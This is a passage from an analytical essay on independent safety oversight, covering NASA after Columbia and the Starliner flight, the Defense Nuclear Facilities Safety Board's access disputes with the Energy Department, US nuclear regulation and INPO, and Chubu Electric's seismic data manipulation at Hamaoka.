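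Safety staff were on the team that studied the foam strike on Columbia, in the engineering room that supported the flight, and on the mission management team, but they said very little. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed this on the fact that they lacked resources and analytical ability independent of the shuttle program. The program decided how much safety support to buy from each center, and its manager had a safety staff of one. At Johnson, a single official ran the center's shuttle safety division, managed safety for the program and represented headquarters at important reviews. Before each launch, this official had to give an independent assessment of work he or she had supervised. Safety staff could not do detailed analyses of their own, so in meetings they could accept the program's analysis or argue with people who knew more.

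Engineers working on the flight did raise concerns, so shared funding does not explain everything. The team studying the strike asked for pictures of the wing, but shuttle managers refused. Engineers at the Johnson and Langley centers exchanged worried emails that never reached the mission management team. The engineers then had to prove that there was a danger without the pictures that might have shown it. Before the analysis began, managers were already telling people to expect "no safety-of-flight issue." Even an independently paid safety officer would have had no reason to support the engineers if the officer shared that belief.

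The lack of independent money also made it harder to test the belief that foam strikes were not dangerous. Engineers estimated the damage to Columbia with a computer model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model could handle. The team running it had recently taken over from a more experienced one in California. NASA had predicted in October 2002 that this move would increase the risk to flights, yet nobody on the safety staff gave the analysis extra scrutiny. The board later tested the strength of the wing's leading-edge panels directly. A safety office with its own budget and authority could have done so years earlier, but one funded by the program would have had to ask the program to pay for an experiment on a question it considered settled.

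### The case for an independent technical authority

The Columbia board recommended moving certain decisions from the shuttle program to an independent technical authority like SUBSAFE's. The authority would control standards and waivers, analyze hazards across the whole vehicle, verify launch readiness, and decide what counted as an anomaly. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own funding and direct command of all shuttle safety staff, much as the Rogers Commission had asked 17 years before.

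NASA's shuttle program listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and it had waived its requirements for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

The power to define an anomaly was more directly relevant to the Columbia accident. Foam strikes went into the program's main problem database only if someone declared them in-flight anomalies. The program could therefore classify a strike as routine and keep it out of the record that might have shown that strikes were not routine. A separate authority would have prevented this, provided its own engineers did not also regard foam strikes as a maintenance issue. The board recognized this weakness, describing culture as a force that can persist through reorganizations and changes of personnel.

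The board cited the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research center that reviews rockets for the US Air Force, as evidence that independent checking works. Its engineers follow a launch from the first design requirements to the analysis after the flight. They have their own laboratories and do their own calculations, and before launch they send the Air Force a letter stating that they have verified the vehicle. The board gave a failure rate of 2.9% for rockets with this verification and 14.6% in the commercial sector.

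The fivefold difference is hard to interpret because the board took the figures from a 2002 briefing and did not give the number of launches, the years or the types of rocket. New rockets tend to fail more often than established ones, so a commercial group with more early flights would do worse no matter who checked it. The Air Force may also have spent more on testing because its satellites were so valuable. The corporation's technical staff of about 2,200 contributed expertise as well as independence, and might have found nearly as many errors if they had worked for the rockets' manufacturers.

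Luck could also account for some of the gap. These percentages could come from, for example, one failure in 34 launches and six in 41. With those counts, if both groups had the same underlying failure rate, the verified rockets would do at least this much better by chance about 9% of the time. The same gap over many more launches would be much less likely to be luck, but it still would not separate the effect of independence from the effect of more engineers.

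### What came after Columbia

NASA was announcing changes while Congress was still reviewing the board's findings. At a September 2003 hearing, published as the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003), the committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, complained that NASA was "trumpeting changes in its safety organization" that did not seem to address any of the problems the board had identified.

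The hearing also covered the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, a group of engineers outside the programs who run their own tests and analyses. A center like this can check a program's beliefs by experiment, which Columbia's safety staff had no means to do. It does not give anyone outside the program sole control over requirements and waivers.

Technical authority was still among NASA's biggest challenges more than two decades after the Columbia accident, according to the advisory panel's latest annual report, which NASA summarized in February 2026. The report also listed staffing, budgets and the way NASA buys spacecraft. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) describes four principles that the panel proposed for technical authority. One was independence from cost and schedule pressure, which the Columbia board had recommended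 in 2003.

### Starliner

The best-documented recent test of NASA's safety checks is the first crewed flight of Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Under NASA's Commercial Crew Program, Boeing and SpaceX developed and owned their vehicles, and NASA certified them and bought flights.

Starliner launched on June 5, 2024, with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard, for a mission of 8 to 14 days. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. It docked after four of the thrusters recovered. NASA sent the capsule home empty in September, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

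The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes the 312-page report by the team that investigated the flight for NASA. Ground tests before the first uncrewed flight, in 2019, had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the inquiries into those flights had often stopped short of the cause, settled for a fix, or accepted the problem as unexplained. NASA agreed to fly a crew anyway. As with the foam, the agency had seen a fault several times, survived it and come to accept it.

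The investigators named three root causes. NASA knew too little about the vehicle because its contract was hands-off. Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, so the thrusters operated outside their qualified range. The Commercial Crew Program accepted greater risk because it wanted two successful providers. NASA admitted in a statement that this goal had influenced engineering and operational decisions.

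The contract put Boeing and its checkers in different organizations, but both wanted Starliner to launch. Isaacman said that witnesses regularly described a belief that the program's managers could succeed only if it did. Schedule pressure was also nearly constant. For 41 months of the five years before the flight, the program was within six months of a planned launch date. The investigators wrote that leaders of the NASA program and Boeing had communicated "a posture of risk acceptance" (quoted in Roberto, 2026).

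After Boeing's Starliner capsule docked, people at NASA spoke up about whether it could safely bring its crew home. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) quotes Russ DeLoach, head of the agency's safety office, who said during the debate that he was focused on "combating organizational silence." In August 2024 senior officials decided against bringing the crew home on Starliner, and they described the decision as unanimous. Steve Stich, who managed the program, said the meetings had been tense but had not involved yelling, while people who spoke to the investigators remembered yelling. Some also felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The Columbia board had found the same reversal of the burden of proof in 2003, but in the Starliner debate the people with doubts prevailed.

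They were probably right to insist, because a thruster in the crew capsule failed during the descent, leaving only one to control movement around that axis. According to the investigators, losing that one too would have killed any crew aboard.

The doubters also had an easier job than the engineers who had raised concerns about Columbia. Starliner could stay at the station for weeks while NASA tested thrusters on the ground, and SpaceX had another capsule that could bring the astronauts back. NASA had this alternative because of its policy of having two providers, which had also encouraged it to take too much risk before the launch.

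NASA did not declare a mishap or a serious close call while Starliner was in orbit. According to the news report *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, a declaration would have put the safety office in charge of the investigation. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the advisory panel, said that the program and Boeing "were signaling return on Starliner was the expected outcome" when other parts of NASA did not agree. Precourt thought an early declaration would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide. The Columbia board had wanted a body outside the program to decide what counts as an anomaly, but without a declaration on Starliner, much of that power seems to have stayed inside the program. NASA did not classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, until February 2026.

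The advisory panel was slow to object as well. Tribou (2025), in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*, reported that the panel had commended NASA's handling of the Starliner mission. By December 2025 the panel was publicly criticizing that handling. Investigators had conducted 66 interviews in the meantime, which suggests that the panel's first verdict was based on too little information, as its 1996 review of the shuttle contract may have been.

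NASA plans to rebuild its own engineering staff and move from "insight" back to "oversight," reversing its 1996 shift, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reports that by June 2026 NASA had replaced some leaders, clarified responsibilities during missions, and formed a team to review how Boeing qualifies the propulsion system. The next Starliner flight, without a crew, still had no date.

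Closer oversight requires staff, and NASA's workforce shrank by more than 20% during 2025, according to GAO's *NASA* (2026), a review of the agency's major projects. The safety panel that Congress created after the Apollo fire can still only advise. *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the panel was preparing to recommend that NASA re-examine its plans for Artemis IV, a mission to land astronauts on the Moon.

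## The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) oversees safety at about 100 facilities where the US Department of Energy (DOE) and its contractors build and dismantle nuclear weapons, handle plutonium and store radioactive waste. Like NASA's safety panel, it can only advise. But it has its own technical staff and inspectors, and the Secretary of Energy must by law respond to its formal recommendations.

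During the Cold War, the department and its predecessors ran these plants and oversaw their safety. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) describes how the government shielded the plants from outside oversight to maximize production, and how workers, neighbors and the environment suffered. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, lawmakers doubted that the department could keep its plants safe, and Congress created the board in 1988. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) suggests that Congress may have put the board outside the department because internal overseers might trade off safety against production.

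Congress left self-regulation in place, however. The statute still calls the Energy Secretary the "operator and regulator" of the facilities (Sosson, 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*), and the board informs the Secretary in both roles. It does not oversee Naval Reactors.

### How the board works

The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three can belong to the same political party. The board has a staff of about 110, most of them technical. Resident inspectors work at five of the department's ten active sites and write weekly reports, and engineers write monthly reports on the other five. The board normally publishes both.

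Much of the board's work consists of letters about particular hazards. At a planned plutonium plant in South Carolina, for example, the designers had assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire with their own senses and get out before radiation reached them. The board pointed out that the department's other plutonium plants did not rely on this assumption. The board can also set a reporting requirement, which gives the department a deadline for a report or briefing.

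The board's strongest tool is the formal recommendation. The board must weigh the risk and whether the remedy is technically and economically feasible, and publish the recommendation for comment. The Secretary of Energy must reply in writing and may accept or reject the recommendation. If the Secretary accepts, the department writes an implementation plan, and the board tracks its progress and reports outstanding problems to Congress. The board cannot license a plant, fine a contractor or order a shutdown.

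This process has changed how the department works. Matthews credits a 1995 recommendation with helping to produce Integrated Safety Management, the department's system for building hazard controls into the plan for each job. But the department rejected a 2019 recommendation on its tritium facilities at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. After that, the board could only ask for annual reports on safety improvements there, and the department missed the one due in April 2026.

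### Recommendation 2004-1

In 2003 the department was planning to loosen its central oversight. Field offices would do more of the work of judging contractors' safety, and contractors would do more to assess themselves. New contracts would also give companies large financial incentives to finish on time and within budget. Naval Reactors did not offer such bonuses to its laboratories' contractors.

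The board held eight public hearings on whether these changes would make a rare but catastrophic accident more likely. In October 2003 it heard from Major General John Barry, executive director of the Columbia board, which had just recommended a separate technical authority for NASA. A. J. Eggenberger, the safety board's vice chairman, was skeptical. According to the DNFSB transcript, Eggenberger asked whether project engineers would begin "throwing everything up to this approval board" and neglect their own analysis. Eggenberger also argued that someone at the top had to be able to say yes or no, or that person was not in charge.

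Barry answered that the program manager would still be responsible for daily operations, and that the separate authority would make sure somebody did a proper technical analysis before anyone waived a requirement. John Mansfield, another board member, was more worried that the Energy Department had no central body that could "blow the whistle and direct the sites," and said the department did not want one.

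Seven months later the board, which had no power to give orders itself, voted unanimously to recommend that the department set up a central authority with that power. DNFSB's *Recommendation 2004-1 to the Secretary of Energy* (2004) asked the department to give a technically competent central body responsibility for nuclear safety requirements and waivers. It also asked the department to keep supporting safety research, and not to delegate safety decisions to field offices and contractors until it had shown that capable people would oversee them.

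That December, the board published a technical report by Matthews, one of its members, explaining the recommendation. Matthews compared the department's plans to NASA's approach before the loss of Columbia, when the agency had handed much of its oversight to a contractor. He suggested separating the department's role as a safety authority from its running of weapons programs. The report also shows why the Naval Reactors model would be hard to copy. Most of the department's senior headquarters leaders stayed only about two years, far less time than the admiral in charge of Naval Reactors, and some field managers had no technical background.

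Matthews's evidence came from small incidents. At one site, workers taking a weapon apart found a crack in its high explosive and stopped. Explosives experts called the crack trivial and recommended continuing with a procedure that nobody had reviewed. At another site, people had grown used to a hazard, as happened with the foam on the shuttle. Workers there had cleaned and discarded hundreds of gloveboxes (sealed cabinets for handling radioactive material) without trouble before a fire broke out in one.

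These cases do not show that decentralization was the cause. In one of Matthews's examples, a site released plutonium-238 in 1994 and did so again in 2003, despite an investigation and new storage requirements. The department evidently had trouble learning from accidents well before the planned changes could have taken effect.

DOE accepted the recommendation in July 2004 and promised that it would "not sacrifice safety to meet production goals" (DOE, 2004). In its implementation plan, it committed to several Central Technical Authorities, although the board had asked for one. The board conditionally accepted a revised plan, which it expected to make a nuclear accident less likely (DNFSB, 2005).

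The board closed the recommendation in May 2014. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Closes Nuclear Safety Oversight Recommendation* (2014) credits it with reviving Integrated Safety Management across the department. However, the board still had not fully verified that federal staff could assure safety, even though the loss of technical competence at the top of the department had been one of its main worries in 2004.

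### The dispute over access

The board needs access to the department's records, meetings and buildings to know what to advise. By law the department must give it "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board considers necessary. In May 2018 the department adopted Order 140.1, under which the department would decide what access the board should have.

At a hearing in August 2018, the board's staff said they had had trouble getting information since May (Insurance Journal, 2018). Some of that information concerned a worker's complaint at Los Alamos National Laboratory and safety problems at the laboratory's plutonium facility. Department officials denied that they were changing their approach to safety.

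Congress sided with the board in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2020, which allowed the Secretary to refuse access only if a person lacks the right security clearance or does not need the information for their work. The act also forbade the board to publish the department's internal deliberations, which confirmed that the board was entitled to see them. The department replaced the order, and in February 2022 the two agencies signed a memorandum of understanding about access.

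That settlement held for less than four years. DNFSB (2025) told Congress that the department had denied the board nothing in the first half of 2025. But from October, a growing number of the board's requests to sites run by the National Nuclear Security Administration, the department's weapons agency, went unfulfilled. On March 10, 2026, two senior department officials told field offices to check with headquarters before answering any request they thought might exceed the board's authority. They wrote that the board was an advisory agency, that it had no right to see draft standards, and that its authority did not cover the safety of nuclear weapons. They also said field staff had complained that some requests went too far.

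DNFSB (2026) disputed most of this in a letter to the Secretary that April, and it has the stronger case on the wording of the law. The law excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the board's functions, but the next sentence, which the officials left out, gives the board access to any weapons information it needs for its work. Congress had also already settled the question of internal deliberations. The officials had a stronger argument when they pointed out that some buildings at these sites are not defense nuclear facilities. The board replied that blacking out information about those buildings could hide facts that mattered to the safety of the nuclear ones.

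By July 2026, the board was reporting to Congress the most significant access problems in its history (DNFSB, 2026). The department had explicitly refused eight requests in six months. One was for the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex, the plant in Texas where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. The weapons agency had also stopped supporting the board's review of electrical testers there while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction. The board was reviewing the testers because stray current from one could get into a nuclear explosive, but it could not complete the review.

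The board was losing information while the department raised production and rewrote its safety rules, changes that may have increased the hazards. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reported that the dispute over the department's Nevada site was still going on in late November.

The public also lost access to information for a time. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* reported that the board had stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it worked with the department on reviewing documents for sensitive information. At least some findings were public again by October, when ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026) described a September staff report on a waste site in New Mexico.

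### One member out of five

The board needs three members for a quorum. From January 2025 it had only two, Thomas Summers and Patricia Lee, and the law let them act as a temporary quorum for a year. Summers left when his term ended in October 2025. The Spokesman-Review reported that month that the board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations by January unless it got new members. It got none, and President Trump had announced no nominations by July 2026. In November the Arms Control Association was still criticizing the White House for not making enough nominations.

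Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to set reporting requirements, so the technical staff could keep working. But some department officials cited the missing quorum as a reason not to answer certain requests. The board replied that the department's duty to cooperate did not depend on a quorum. The board has clearly lost, however, the ability to issue a recommendation that the Secretary must answer.

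None of this required a budget cut. Congress gave the board $42 million for fiscal 2026, and the White House asked for $45 million for 2027. The board has its own money and staff, but both it and the department answer to the president, who chooses the board's members and the Secretary. The same act that strengthened the board's access also barred members, in most cases, from staying on after their terms ended, which made vacancies more damaging.

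Filling the seats does not guarantee a strong board, either. According to GAO, two outside assessments in 2018 found that the members' relationship was divisive and dysfunctional and had damaged morale and the staff's confidence in them. The department adopted Order 140.1 that same year. By 2025 the board had fully addressed 36 of 41 recommendations for improving its management.

### Advice or command

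Supporters of an advisory board argue that it leaves responsibility with the people who run the plants. The board took this view in 2004, writing that the department's leaders could delegate responsibility for safety but never give it up. If managers needed the board's approval for each operation, they might do only enough to get it, much as Eggenberger feared NASA's engineers would. An advisory board can also question a doubtful assumption without proving that anyone has broken a rule, as the board did with the South Carolina plant. Employees may talk more openly to inspectors who cannot punish them. By the board's account, the department cooperated fully for most of three decades.

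But all of this depends on a Secretary who is willing to listen. The same official runs the plants, regulates them and decides whether to accept the board's advice. Even accepted advice may not lead to action. In 2021 the Secretary accepted a recommendation to strengthen nuclear safety requirements, but by July 2026 the department still had not delivered everything it had promised in response.

Binding power matters most when the operator does not reply. A regulator that issues licenses can withhold one until it gets the documents it needs, so the delay holds up the operator. SUBSAFE can also withhold certification. When the weapons agency stopped helping with the review of the Pantex testers, the board had to drop its review and had no power to stop the plant from using the testers.

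Binding authority does not help a regulator against a danger that nobody has noticed. Matthews notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian plants, considered Davis-Besse in Ohio the top performer in its region until 2002, when inspections found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel. Binding authority would have been more useful in the 2026 dispute, because the board knew what it wanted to examine. Congress could address that problem without making the board a full regulator, for example by delaying exemptions from nuclear safety rules until the board has seen the analysis behind them.

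## Splitting nuclear regulators from nuclear promoters in the United States and Japan

In 1974, Congress decided that one agency should not both promote and regulate nuclear power, so it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Japan made the same change in 2012, after the Fukushima accident. Both countries gave their regulators the power to keep a reactor from running, which the defense board lacks.

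### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

From the 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote the civilian nuclear industry and protect the public from it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Governing Legislation* explains that the Atomic Energy Act provides for both developing and regulating nuclear materials and plants.

An agency with a dual mandate to promote and regulate nuclear power can make bad safety decisions even if none of its officials are corrupt. Suppose its engineers want a larger emergency cooling system in every new reactor. The cost and delay would immediately set back the agency's own program, while the benefit, an accident that never happens, would be invisible. The commissioners who weigh the two will be judged largely by how many reactors get built. If they approve a weak design, it may run for years before the missing cooling capacity matters,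 so their decision becomes a latent condition.

During the 1960s, according to the NRC's account of its origins, a growing number of critics said the AEC's rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. By 1974, supporters of nuclear power also wanted to separate regulating it from promoting it. They presumably saw that safety assurances from an agency that promoted the industry would not reassure many people.

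President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. According to the official history by Wellock and Boyle (2025), the NRC and a new Energy Research and Development Administration both opened on January 19, 1975. The development agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, was given the weapons plants. The department therefore still regulated itself in 1988, when Congress added the defense board.

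Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) put reactor safety under a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose commissioners had no development program to defend. The split did much less to change what the regulators knew. The NRC started with the AEC's regulatory staff and rules, and it still relied heavily on analyses from the companies that wanted licenses. In March 1979, part of the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The AEC had approved the reactor's construction, and the NRC had licensed it to operate.

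### The industry's own inspectors

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the utilities saw that one company's accident could hurt all of them, and that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The industry funds and oversees INPO but also gave it the authority to press individual members to change, an arrangement that an NRC document calls unique.

INPO reviews plants with teams of experienced operators and monitors the plants' performance data between visits. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes an online system that lets a station compare its reactors with one another and a company compare its plants with the rest of the industry. When INPO finds a large enough gap, it writes up an area for improvement.

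The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its reviews private, so managers can admit a problem to INPO without also telling reporters or shareholders, and reviewers can be blunt. But the public cannot tell whether INPO has been tough on a plant or lenient.

INPO cannot revoke a license, so its influence depends on the people who run the companies. In 2010, when Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* examined INPO as a model for offshore drilling, executives representing every US nuclear station took part in its work. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, called chief executives' involvement the key to its success. A plant manager can dispute an inspector's findings for months, but it is harder to ignore a boss who has just compared the plant with a competitor's.

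The companies also have money at stake, because the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, makes reactor owners share the cost of a sufficiently large accident at any plant. Jack Devanney, a blogger who rates INPO's inspectors far above the NRC's, argues that Three Mile Island made the utilities realize they were insuring one another.

A year after the accident, US reactors were running about 60% of the time. By 2010 the figure had been above 90% for three years, and the head of the industry's policy organization gave INPO significant credit. INPO probably deserves some, since a plant that keeps breaking down is usually neither profitable nor safe. But the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and operators gained decades of experience. Time in operation is also an imperfect measure of safety, since a plant can raise it by putting off an inspection, and Davis-Besse kept running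 while acid corroded its reactor vessel.

Peer reviewers are independent of the plant's managers but not of the industry. Visiting operators should be good at recognizing a plant that has fallen behind the others, but they are much less likely to question a practice that every plant follows, because their own plants follow it too. The government regulator, the NRC, is supposed to catch what they miss, though it also works closely with INPO. The two jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), in which the country accounts for its nuclear safety to other governments.

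INPO also has no power over companies that don't join. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear startups were balking at joining in April 2026. An accident at one of them could still damage all of INPO's members.

### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan was slower to separate nuclear regulation from promotion. Until 2012 its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company.

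To investigate the Fukushima accident, Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission for the first time. In its report, *The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, the commission called the accident man-made and concluded that the utilities had captured their regulators. It blamed this largely on the regulators knowing less about the plants than the companies did. The regulators depended on the companies for information and put off rules that the companies opposed.

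Moving the safety agency out of the ministry would not by itself close that gap in expertise.

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) opened in September 2012 under the Ministry of the Environment. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, and the law restricts staff transfers back to ministries that promote nuclear power. The NRA publishes nearly all of its dealings with power companies. Its new standards took effect in July 2013 and required much more demanding assessments of earthquakes and tsunamis. Every reactor had to pass a review under these standards before restarting.

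### The earthquake data at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant stands on the coast about 200 kilometers west of Tokyo, in the area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake along the Nankai Trough. Chubu shut the plant down in 2011 at the government's request. In 2014 and 2015 it applied to restart reactors 3 and 4.

The review depended on the design basis ground motion, the strongest shaking that the plant must be able to withstand. Chubu estimated this partly by computer simulation. Nobody can predict exactly how a fault will break, so the simulation fills in some details with random numbers, and each run produces a different seismic wave. Chubu told the NRA that it ran each earthquake scenario 20 times, averaged the results, and used the wave closest to the average, which it called the representative wave.

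Chubu Electric's *Report on Inappropriateness in the Formulation of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* (2026) describes two ways the company cheated. From about 2012 at the latest, it produced many sets (perhaps 100) of 20 waves each and chose the set whose representative wave it preferred. From 2018 it also used a cruder method. Staff put all the waves, about 2,000 in the report's example, into a spreadsheet and picked one that stayed within a design limit the company had already set. They then chose 19 others that made it look average.

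The second method began after the NRA became stricter. At a meeting in May 2018, the regulator told Chubu to assess earthquakes on a fault close to the plant, and to assume that ruptures near the site could start shallower than the 8 kilometers Chubu had used. Chubu agreed to 5 kilometers and had to redo its calculations. The NRA was not captured as its predecessor had been, but Chubu was rigging the results while the NRA negotiated with it over the assumptions.

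A committee of outside lawyers later found improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 assessments under suspicion, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The committee lacked the documents to judge the other 17. In March 2026 Chubu still could not say how much the manipulation had changed its results. In *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, written for a citizens' group critical of nuclear power, Kamisawa (2026) suspects that staff wanted to avoid estimates far above the shaking already assumed in the design.

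The committee did not directly link Chubu's president or chairman to the manipulation. But top management had made an early restart a key business target and had harshly reprimanded the team over the slow review, as ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reported. The same kind of schedule pressure affected the shuttle and Starliner programs.

In 2018 the NRA complained that Chubu kept leaving necessary evidence out of its review documents, and Chubu responded by appointing experienced engineers from outside the earthquake team to check the documents. These engineers worked in the same department as the team. For a long time their role did not appear in the company's written rules, and no rule required the person approving a document to confirm that anyone had dealt with their comments. The department's quality assurance staff did not challenge the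 lack of a written plan for the work, and internal auditors mostly checked whether people followed rules.

From August 2018, staff in the department within the company repeatedly objected that the documents did not describe what the team was doing. Whistleblowers raised the matter in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed their concerns, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The NRA continued its review and in September 2023 approved a figure of 1,200 gal (a gal is a unit of acceleration), as ARY News' *Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks* reported.

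### What the regulator could have seen

The NRA learned of the fraud in February 2025 through the whistleblower channel provided by Japan's reactor law, according to *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*. The agency kept the case quiet to protect the informant and investigate carefully. In May it began questioning Chubu, and a department there told the company's president that it could explain everything on technical grounds.

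On October 30 the NRA asked for the contractor's original simulation reports. Less than four weeks later the department admitted to Chubu's compliance office that it had no reasonable explanation for their contents. Chubu reported both methods to the NRA in December and announced the problem on January 5, 2026.

Organizational independence helped here because the whistleblower could go to a body that did not answer to Chubu's managers and that could demand documents and stop the review. But the reports that exposed the fraud had existed for years while the NRA reviewed the plant's earthquake risk. Although the NRA had cut its ties to the promoters, it still depended on Chubu for information. The Navy seems to have had the same problem with the Bradken castings.

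Studying Chubu's submissions more closely might not have revealed the manipulation, because the representative wave was in fact the closest to the average of the 20 waves shown. Chubu had picked the other 19 to make it so. Nuclear Engineering International's *Hamaoka safety review suspended* quotes Koshun Yamaoka, the commissioner in charge of reviewing earthquake data, as saying that the company "manipulated diagrams to make their data appear plausible."

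The NRA could have run some simulations itself. Suppose Chubu always chose the weakest representative wave from 100 sets. If the NRA had produced a single set for the same scenario, its representative wave would have been stronger than Chubu's about 99% of the time. One such result would be little evidence of cheating, since it would also happen half the time with an honest company. But if the NRA had repeated the test for ten unrelated scenarios, an honest company's waves would have been weaker in all ten only about once in a thousand tries, and a cheating company's about 90% of the time. The ten tests would have needed 200 simulated waves, a tenth of what Chubu might have produced for a single scenario.

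The real signal would have been less clear, because staff compared whole curves and did not always take the weakest wave. The test would also have required NRA staff who could run the model. Even so, the threat of such a test might have been enough to deter manipulation. At a parliamentary hearing in November 2026, the lawmaker Kotaro Tatsumi, citing the outside committee's report, said that Chubu's staff had feared an NRA cross-check above all, and that some of the manipulation would never have happened if the NRA had run cross-checks. This account comes from *Regulator should run its own analysis* (2026) in Shimbun Akahata, the newspaper of Tatsumi's Communist Party.

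Shinsuke Yamanaka, the NRA's chairman, told the hearing that the authority would not do cross-checks but was considering requiring companies to make important data traceable. That requirement would have caught at least part of this fraud, since some of the contractor's reports recorded that Chubu had swapped waves. But the reports left out the waves Chubu had rejected, and the company had given many of its instructions in meetings and emails. Employees said they had used the cruder method in 80 cases, but by March 2026 the contractor's reports had confirmed only three, and a company that expected an audit could keep even fewer records.

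The NRA could also choose the random numbers itself. Both of Chubu's methods worked only because the company could keep generating waves until a convenient one appeared. If the NRA issued the numbers for each scenario and the company had to use them, it would have no waves to choose between, and the NRA could repeat any run that looked odd.

The NRA had reason to consider such precautions before the tip. In 2021 it halted its review of the Tsuruga plant because the operator had altered geological data so that a fault under the site looked less active, according to Japan Today's *Watchdog halts Tsuruga nuclear safety assessment after data tampering* (2021). Yet in January 2026 Yamanaka said the NRA did not plan to look for similar fraud at plants other than Hamaoka, according to Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric's Data Fraud Undermines Japan's Nuclear Energy Policy* (2026). Chubu was caught because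 someone reported it, so the lack of known cases elsewhere is weak evidence that there are none.

The NRA's secretariat later found that Chubu had continued the fraud after the investigation began (Jiji Press, *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe*, 2026). In September, Chubu's president and chairman announced their resignations, and the company said it would withdraw both applications and eventually apply again. Japanese media reported on December 1 that the secretariat had put the case in the most serious of four categories and that a penalty was likely by the end of the year (Zhang, *Seismic data fraud at a Japanese nuclear plant rated "most serious"*, 2026). Neither reactor had restarted, so the NRA found this latent condition before it could contribute to an accident.

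### The NRC since 2025

In the United States, the government itself has put this separation under pressure. In 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. Congress had taken the job of encouraging the industry away from the regulators in 1974.

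The changes that followed include 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter to the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September. The NRC has also reorganized itself and revised its reactor oversight program. The letter supports efficient regulation but questions whether anyone has studied the combined effect of these changes. It also requests the formal objections that NRC staff have filed, which would help outsiders judge whether the agency's engineers agree with its leaders, much as written dissents do at Naval Reactors.

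One proposal would end the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. Plants must now make reasonable efforts to reduce exposure even when it is already within legal limits. The NRC would replace this requirement with set thresholds, let plants average some workers' doses over several years, and allow them in certain circumstances to apply for higher public dose limits. Rowe (2026), in *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation as low as possible*, reported that the NRC maintains the public would still have "reasonable assurance of adequate protection."

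There is a reasonable case for some of this. People blame a regulator for accidents but seldom for plants that never get built, so an agency responsible only for safety may demand precautions that cost more than they are worth. The AEC at least had to consider both safety and the need for new plants. Nieh has argued that fast-growing demand for power requires regulators to license reactors more quickly, and that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026, *'Independence does not mean isolation'*). An elected president can also claim a better right than appointed commissioners to decide how much the country should pay for safety.

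This is a problem because the same agency would again be making that trade-off and judging whether a reactor is safe. If Congress wants more reactors, it can subsidize them or openly change the safety standard, and leave the NRC to judge whether a design meets it. Approval from a regulator that has been told to encourage construction is weaker evidence that a reactor is safe, even if the regulator's engineers are as careful as before.

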